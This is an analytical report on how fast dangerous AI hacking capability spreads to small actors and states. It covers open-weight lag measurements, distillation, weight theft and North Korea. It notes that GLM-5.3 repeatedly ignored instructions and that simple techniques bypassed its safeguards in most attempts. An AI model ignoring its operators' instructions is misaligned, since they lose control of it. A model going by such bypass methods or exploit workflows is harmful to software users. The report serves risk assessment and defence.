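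Measuring k is the hard part. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index and estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from extra training compute and how much from better software. It finds that reaching the same capability each year takes about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower figure from an experiment. They trained small models with public recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, or about seven hours on one data-centre chip. Over the six years, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

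At the high end, Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, has a higher figure in its title. The table combines each estimate with a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Yearly fall in cost (k) | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
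|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware alone | none | 1.4 | 20.5 |
| Patel and Han, small public models | 1.9 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Epoch AI, frontier models | 6 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | 10 | 14 | 2.6 |
| LessWrong post | 60 | 84 | 1.6 |

The 60-fold figure is hard to rely on. A commenter on the post points out that reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer can use less compute in training and more each time the model runs. Training compute then no longer measures all the compute an ability requires, which is a problem for the other rows too.

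### Running a model at home

Running costs are also falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls five- to tenfold a year. Some of that decline comes from competition between sellers, not from better technology. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history.

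Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. The fuller text, preserved on the Longterm Wiki, puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a single gaming card that costs less than $2,500. It adds that developers may tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the lag in real use could be somewhat longer. Toner's rule of thumb is a couple of years.

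These lags are much shorter than most of the waits in the table because someone with a large budget has already trained the model and published its weights. A small actor who has to build a model from scratch will probably wait years, while one who can use other people's models may wait months.

### Gains that stay inside a company

For a small actor, the k that matters is the one for methods it can use. The leading companies may be improving much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, reports OpenAI's pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

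*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these numbers. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

This doesn't mean that training costs are now falling seven times as fast, because a company can lower its loss by spending more on computation as well as by using it better, and the published scores don't separate the two. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up pretraining. On this account, the company fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores had barely changed between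 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits that explanation. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about loss in general in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which lists the drawbacks of using loss as the basis for a limit on AI development. The paper also includes a curve for Anthropic's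 models, which falls over time as well.

Even if better methods explain most of the acceleration, they help a small actor only once people outside the company can use them. Pachocki worried that even the scores OpenAI published would show competitors where the company stood. METR found that Anthropic also guards information that could speed up its rivals. Suppose a company's methods and hardware cut its costs tenfold a year, but outsiders can use only some of the improvements and cut theirs threefold. After three years, a capability that first cost $100 million costs the company $100,000 and everyone else $3.7 million. Published papers, open-weight releases and staff who change jobs narrow such a gap, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

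### Savings that need a big training run

Many algorithms make a large difference only in large training runs, which is another reason to doubt that frontier rates apply to small actors. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each fragment of text, cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

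*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers swapped a small transformer's modern components for older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. All the changes since the LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for better data, mixture of experts and better ways of splitting up text brought the total to about 76 times, far below the earlier estimate.

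Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their benchmark for 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. A change in how developers divide computation between model size and training text contributes a further factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that developers with big budgets have gained far more from algorithms than those with small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress has mostly favoured large scales.

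The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 depends on extrapolating far beyond them. Patel and Han also found larger gains from data at small scale than Gundlach and colleagues allowed for. They suggest that small models benefit more from carefully chosen text because their capacity is limited.

The bigger problem, though, is that the study's small runs are far smaller than those a small actor could afford. Gundlach and colleagues put algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold over a decade for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the gain from hardware, but one data-centre chip finishes such a run in 25 seconds. Their large run, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, would keep the same chip busy for about a year and cost roughly $9,000 at the 2025 price that the commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gave. Someone with $100,000 could afford ten such runs, so a small actor could already benefit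 from the savings that the study found. The objection applies to methods that help only in much larger runs, and because the study stops in 2023, it can't show how many of the newest methods are of that kind.

Scale dependence also makes a single value of k unreliable over large falls in cost, because each new algorithm saves less as the training run needed for a capability shrinks. Suppose the cost falls tenfold a year until it reaches $10 million, fivefold a year from there to $1 million, and twofold a year after that. Getting from $100 million to $100,000 then takes almost six years, instead of the three it would take if the cost kept falling tenfold a year.

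### Whether small budgets catch up

Four months before that study appeared, its lead author had argued for nearly the opposite conclusion. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a standard formula for the lowest loss that C operations of training can achieve:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest shrinks ever more slowly as C grows, because each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30 per cent of what is left.

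In one comparison, a developer who always spends $1,000 competes with one who starts there and increases spending about 3.6-fold each year. Both get hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The gap between their models' losses peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the richer developer is spending about 340,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to about 0.09. After twenty years it is about 0.01. With an older version of the formula, the gap peaks after about ten years but follows the same pattern.

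The argument assumes that both developers gain equally from new algorithms, which the later study disputes. It also assumes that a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability, which can fail on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that small differences can matter a great deal in contests between opponents. They are also unsure whether their model holds for AI systems that learn from data they generate themselves instead of human text.

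If they are right, cheap models should close in on the best ones. If new algorithms instead help large training runs most, the gap should persist or widen for anyone training on a small budget. Their own data are mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million fragments of text to use, the best were rapidly catching up with the best models at any price. For training cost, they had only a rough proxy, the number of weights. By that measure the gap seemed constant or growing, but they called the result inconclusive.

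Newer data also don't settle whether those behind the frontier can catch up. The loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen faster, whereas the formula predicts a gradual flattening if spending and efficiency grow steadily. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the OpenAI figures as support for further room to improve in pretraining. The leading models also continue to improve on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November 2026. But models that run on gaming cards were less than a year behind the frontier in 2025, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a similar lag for the best open-weight model on hacking tests. There is therefore a good case that people who use models can catch up, but only a weak case that people who train them can.

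A small actor may not need to catch up with the frontier models. If a certain level of hacking skill is enough to shut down a power grid, reaching that level gets cheaper whether or not the frontier moves further ahead. The gap matters mainly because defenders may have the better model, which helps only if they have used it to fix the grid before the attack.

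## Downloading, copying or stealing a model instead of building one

A small actor can avoid the cost of training a model from scratch by using somebody else's. It can download an open-weight model. If the model is closed, meaning its weights stay on the developer's servers, the actor can collect its answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, or steal the weights. Downloading is by far the easiest, and researchers have measured how long small actors have to wait for a model they can download. Most of the measurements concern hacking, where test results are easy to check.

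### What a download provides

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion weights and an MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell it freely. At one byte per weight it takes up 320 gigabytes, which is far too much for a gaming card, but a server with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre chips has twice the memory it needs. The download is free, and a small actor can rent such a server or pay a hosting company for each use.

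These models are cheap to use. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A long simulated attack, in which the model processed 100 million fragments of text, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

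Anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies, so a decision to publish is permanent.

But small actors depend on a developer's decision to publish its model. Z.ai is a listed company with revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too. If companies like this stopped publishing their best models, new capabilities would reach small actors more slowly, but the existing models would stay in circulation.

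### Copying from a stronger model's answers

The second method is distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. This is cheaper than ordinary training because the answers contain worked solutions, which the weaker model would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

In 2023 a Stanford team used 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to train a small Meta model to follow instructions. The project, called Alpaca, cost less than $600. Later that year Gudibande and colleagues tested this kind of imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Their copies picked up ChatGPT's style and at first impressed human judges, but more careful tests showed little improvement on tasks that the copied examples didn't cover well. Imitation didn't give these small models the knowledge they lacked.

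A small actor would therefore do better to start with a good open-weight model and copy one narrow skill. With invented numbers, 100,000 worked solutions of 20,000 fragments each, at $20 per million fragments, would cost $40,000. Getting the solutions is probably harder than paying for them. Copying a hacking skill, for example, requires many requests about hacking, and the company that sells access can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts that send suspiciously many.

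But blocking such copying may not slow open-weight models for long. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A computer can check whether an attack worked, so a model can learn from its own attempts without a stronger model to imitate.

### How researchers measure the lag

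To measure the diffusion lag, researchers test a new open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did equally well, and count the months between the two releases:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model that matches it.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen were suitable for a technically minded beginner, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience in security, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

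The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, so the lag here was almost seven months. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

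CAISI combined several sets of tests into one score. Its method gives each model an ability a and each task a difficulty d, such that

odds of success = 10^((a − d)/400).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. A model rated 400 points higher has about a 91 per cent chance. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was again close to Opus 4.6, from February.

| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Lag in months |
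|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |
| CAISI, combined score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | the best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, general index | best since January 2026 | the best closed models | 4 on average |

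The last two rows come from separate measurements by Epoch AI, which published the hacking figure in October 2026, according to its page *Open-weight models*. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the tests were different.

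The lag is measured using the best open-weight model, and other open-weight models can be much further behind. On the cyber range, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hacking models when it came out.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and only matched the models from before those gains. CAISI ran ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web-page code. The model is given each flaw and its fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

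The next strong open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The overall score also gives credit for the early stages of an attack, which may be of little use to a criminal who can't finish it.

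The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests, to which developers can tune their models, underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The same post warns that testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. AISI used its own tasks, which probably reduces the problem of tuning. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

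All these lags start from a release date, but a company has a model for some time before releasing it, so the full time between a capability's first appearance and its arrival on the open internet is somewhat longer. Defenders can benefit from the extra weeks only if the company tells them about the capability.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to make a computer do what an attacker wants. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, mainly because of its ability to build exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that the model could turn a flaw into a component of an attack and then combine several components into a complete attack. Few outsiders could check this, and the claims were doubted enough that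 Ho (2026) gathered all the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It then published the weights, a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the new model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the test, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described the two models' exploit results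 as a near match.

Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But other evaluators also found the model unusually capable. CAISI rated it the best open-weight model at hacking. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better.

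Epoch AI's hacking index places GLM-5.3 further behind. A lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, puts it level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, because the index averages many skills and Anthropic looked at the one that had worried it most, building exploits. A model can catch up in that skill while remaining behind in other parts of hacking, so the lag that matters to a defender depends on which skill the attacker lacks.

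The most realistic test came from Epoch AI in October. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to act like an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They exploited a delay in how software companies distribute security fixes. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a fix some time before the fix reaches users. Until it does, anyone who reads the new code carefully can work out what is wrong with the code users are still running. This used to take a lot of expertise, or access to a restricted model.

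Working without human help, GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking or downloading anything. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved login details and impersonate the victim online. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attack took 12. In one case it found a way to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still stopped it from reading the file. It then diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until the attack worked. For the most recent versions it also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

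Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment and early experiments. A criminal would also have to pay for some of that preparation, but only once, and a well-funded small actor could afford even the full amount. No provider's safeguards interfered, although the researchers had presented the task as a security exercise.

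The same approach failed against Chrome after about another $100,000 of spending. This shows that the result depends heavily on the target. Ament and colleagues don't think it shows that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Firefox has about 200 million users, so an attack on its current version is serious, but a web page that steals files is far less harmful than an attack that causes mass death.

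### Whether the predicted harm arrived

People had warned in April about what would happen if a model like Mythos Preview got out. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said that in the hands of criminals or hostile states it would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers would have access to previously unknown flaws in essentially all software.

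Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, collected these statements to test them against events. Some weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, he argued that the model had crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as "an acceleration" of existing trouble rather than a step change.

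A wave of announcements then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-hosting service GitLab, and people called it "Black October". Reports of actual hacks also rose, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident at the end of the month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still mostly agreed with his earlier argument but was "nervous about it", and he noted that he isn't a security expert. He now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, turbulent period in which the whole industry has to change how it handles software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting disaster.

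He stays fairly calm mainly because an exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone with the Firefox exploit must still get victims to visit the page, and then do something harmful with what the exploit steals. He also notes that cryptocurrency firms have always suffered many hacks, so one more is little evidence about AI.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe agrees with Lambert that crime involves many steps. But he argues that no single step limits most criminal hacking, so a model that helps a little with every step could transform it. He imagines a criminal managing teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them while the criminal is away. Because the model runs on the criminal's own machines, no company sees any of this. If Saxe is right, Lambert's argument holds only while models are good at just a few of the steps.

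The October announcements are poor evidence for either view. Announcing a flaw usually means someone has found it and is trying to get it fixed, so a surge can mean defenders are working hard. Epoch AI had already seen a jump in announcements after Mythos Preview, well before GLM-5.3 existed. Damage figures would be better evidence, but victims often hide attacks, and it is hard to tell which model an attacker used.

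Lambert's reasoning about April also has a gap. Modest harm followed the release of GLM-5.3 in August, but by then defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. If the weights had leaked in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time, so we can't infer from the August release how much harm a leak would have done.

Two months without a catastrophe do show, though, that anyone who expected an open-weight model of this kind to cripple basic infrastructure within weeks was wrong. They don't refute Anthropic's weaker claim that the consequences could be severe.

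### Using the time before a capability spreads

Those five months are an example of Toner's adaptation buffer. In her view, governments and companies can learn from a leading model roughly what criminals will be able to do some months later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued more generally for preparing for such capabilities, to complement efforts to change what AI systems can do.

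To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay wide access to new capabilities for a limited time and that researchers get better at predicting which dangerous skills will come next. Z.ai's two-week delay helped only a little, because it was about a tenth of the time between Anthropic's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

For hacking, she proposes warning the operators of critical infrastructure and helping them change their practices, putting the best models into defensive tools before attackers have equivalents, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. She calls these sketches by a non-expert, but much of what happened in 2026 resembles them. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak. Firefox and Chrome moved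 to weekly updates. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such capabilities away from malicious users.

But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix reaches their computer, and the Firefox experiment shows that the fix itself can help an attacker. A defender who finds 10,000 flaws has to publish many fixes, and each one is a clue for anyone whose model can read it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready for release, then distributing them faster. Browsers can distribute fixes quickly because they update themselves. A hospital or water company with old equipment may take months to install an update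 or never get one, so a five-month buffer is of limited use to it.

Toner thinks that defenders' better models can help somewhat in some cases, but only as one part of preparing. A commenter on her essay noted that "automation isn't automatic". Someone has to pay for the better model, point it at the right systems and install what it recommends, and an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't done so.

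The length of the buffer also depends on the attacker. Toner's rule of thumb, a couple of years, was for running a model on a gaming chip at home. GLM-5.3 needs a server, so a group that can rent one has had this capability since August 2026, while a teenager with a gaming computer may have to wait for a smaller model.

Toner limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience with new technologies that put powerful tools into the wrong hands, and they have usually adapted. They have no experience with machines smarter than they are, so she is much less confident that adapting over time would help against those. There are other reasons to agree with her. The buffer exists because the first people to have a capability are mostly careful and can show others what to expect. If a system is dangerous because its own developer can't control it, the first instance may cause the catastrophe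 before others can prepare. A defender who needs an equally advanced system to fight it may also be unable to trust that system.

Even an older model could escape the control of a small actor who uses it carelessly, like the four founders with their money-making system. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. This is an unwelcome trait in a capable hacking tool that anyone can run unsupervised, though a model that ignores instructions is still very far from one that nobody can stop.

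### What the lag implies for GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute reported a much bigger advance, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took it over unaided in every run they completed, and did original security research to do so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

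OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model will match it between March and June 2027. If the lag is ten months, the top of AISI's range for 2025, the date would be September 2027.

"The Last Ones" gives another way to estimate the date. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that range, in April 2026. Kimi K3 completed it in July, and Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights by the 27th, so the first open-weight success came less than four months after the first closed one. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models managed six and seven. An attacker who can keep trying might not mind. At 10 per cent per attempt, 22 independent attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success:

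1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, the failed attempts would set off alarms, and after a few the defenders would probably close the entry point.

These dates could easily be wrong. AISI warned in July that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that closed models had made since April. GLM-5.3 then came close to repeating one of them, which is encouraging for the method but is only one case. The new abilities may depend on training runs that the publishers of open-weight models can't yet afford. Those companies, or their governments, may also decide that a model this good at hacking is too dangerous to publish. On the other hand, the count should perhaps start earlier, because GPT-6 Astra came out before GPT-6.2 Astra and had also solved Zero Energy.

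The test was also easier than an attack on a real company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than intended. Even so, if an open-weight model could do the same for a similar price, 1,000 attempts would cost about $168,000. A small group could then attack more companies than any criminal gang has staff for. Whether those attacks could also cause a catastrophe depends on what the companies' networks control and how fast the companies could recover, and the test doesn't measure either.

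### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model would remove the wait. A thief who copied the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra tomorrow would have its full abilities before defenders had time to prepare.

Weights are just a file. At a billion bits a second, a model the size of GLM-5.3 would take

(320 × 10⁹ × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 2,560 seconds,

or about 43 minutes, to copy over a network. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to a million bits a second, the same copy takes a month, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic introduced a limit on outgoing traffic in 2025. The company still has to run the model for its customers, so the weights have to be in the memory of many machines at once, and it can't simply lock them in a safe.

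The usual way to grade a laboratory's protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels, each based on the most capable attacker that the level should usually stop. The report also describes 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Attacker's budget |
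|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an amateur | one person, several days | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | a professional hacker looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | a crime syndicate or an insider | ten people, several months | up to $1 million |
| 4 | a leading state's hackers, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year | up to $10 million |
| 5 | the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | up to $1 billion |

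Almost every small actor falls within the first three levels, so a laboratory that actually reached level 3 would be safe from most of them. State hackers have much greater resources, and defending against them requires the top two levels. Nevo and colleagues thought that protection against the most capable states would take years of further investment. A laboratory can't prove its level by saying it knows of no thefts, because a careful thief copies the model and leaves the original file in place.

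The best-known leaks happened without a sophisticated break-in, after companies had let model weights leave their own servers. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an employee at one of the French company Mistral's early customers leaked a Mistral model. A laboratory with a dangerous model would presumably keep the weights on its own servers, but these cases show that a small actor needn't defeat a laboratory's defences if someone with permission to use the file is willing to share it.

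RAND's levels also rank attackers by people, time and money, and AI is changing what attackers can do with them. A group with $10,000 belongs at level 2, but if that money pays for dozens of attacks like those on Zero Energy, the group might be able to do what once took a much larger team. The company being attacked would also have AI defenders, probably better ones, so it is hard to know whether attackers or defenders gain more. A laboratory that met level 3 against human hackers should still test its defenses again, with its own newest model as the attacker.

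Stealing a model makes little sense for most small actors while companies keep publishing strong weights. Theft is risky and difficult, and at the current lag between private and published models, it puts the thief about half a year ahead of someone who waits to download a comparable model. It makes more sense for an attacker who wants to strike before defenders have prepared, or who expects that nobody will ever publish a model as capable as the stolen one.

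## What a rogue state could build

Like a small actor, an isolated government can download or steal a model. It can also try to build a large data centre and train its own model, which small actors can't afford to do. North Korea is the main case because it has been very good at stealing money and has almost no legal access to advanced chips.

### The label and what sets a state apart

Ronald Reagan spoke of "outlaw states" in 1985, and the Clinton administration developed the idea after the Cold War. In 1994 Anthony Lake, the US national security adviser, named five such states: North Korea, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Iraq. The State Department replaced "rogue states" with "states of concern" in 2000, but in 2002 George W. Bush called three countries an "axis of evil". Critics such as Noam Chomsky consider the term propaganda for American foreign policy, and some apply it to the United States.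 Turkish leaders have applied it to Greece, Syria and Armenia.

The word "rogue" also suggests that these governments are irrational, which is a separate claim and may be false. Their resources are what matter for AI risk. A government can tax millions of people and assign its best students to a project. It has land where no foreign police can go, an intelligence service that can bribe people and set up front companies, and courts that won't extradite its hackers. It also has more to lose than a hacking group, which can dissolve and reappear under another name. A ruling family with an army and a capital city can't do that, so other governments can threaten what it has.

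### What North Korea does with AI

In November 2026 North Korean state television showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which appears to be the country's first. It answers science and technology questions in Korean and English, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), which relays an analysis by the think tank 38 North. Researchers at Kim Il Sung University and a software company in Pyongyang developed it, according to The News International's *North Korea unveils ‘Fountain of Wisdom’ AI chatbot with strict limits* (2026). *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a warning to users not to ask "questions with socio-political content or uncultured questions".

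The chatbot is weak evidence that North Korea can train a good model, because a competent team can make such a chatbot by adapting an open-weight model on a single server. The country's hackers are better evidence of what it can do with AI. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports Google's finding that a suspected North Korean group attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The group used AI to help deceive its victims and exploited AI coding assistants to distribute malware.

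Iran is also under heavy sanctions, but it sells oil, has a much larger economy and publishes far more scientific research. Its hackers use foreign models too. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian state-backed groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the government hackers it had identified.

### Money

Late on 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of it within about 20 minutes. Lambert mentioned this loss when he reconsidered his view of open models. Binance first said that the attacker may have taken over an engineer's laptop and used it to submit withdrawals, according to Martin's *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (2026). The FBI blames a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency*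 (2026). Harrison Dupré writes that investigators believe the hackers had help from AI.

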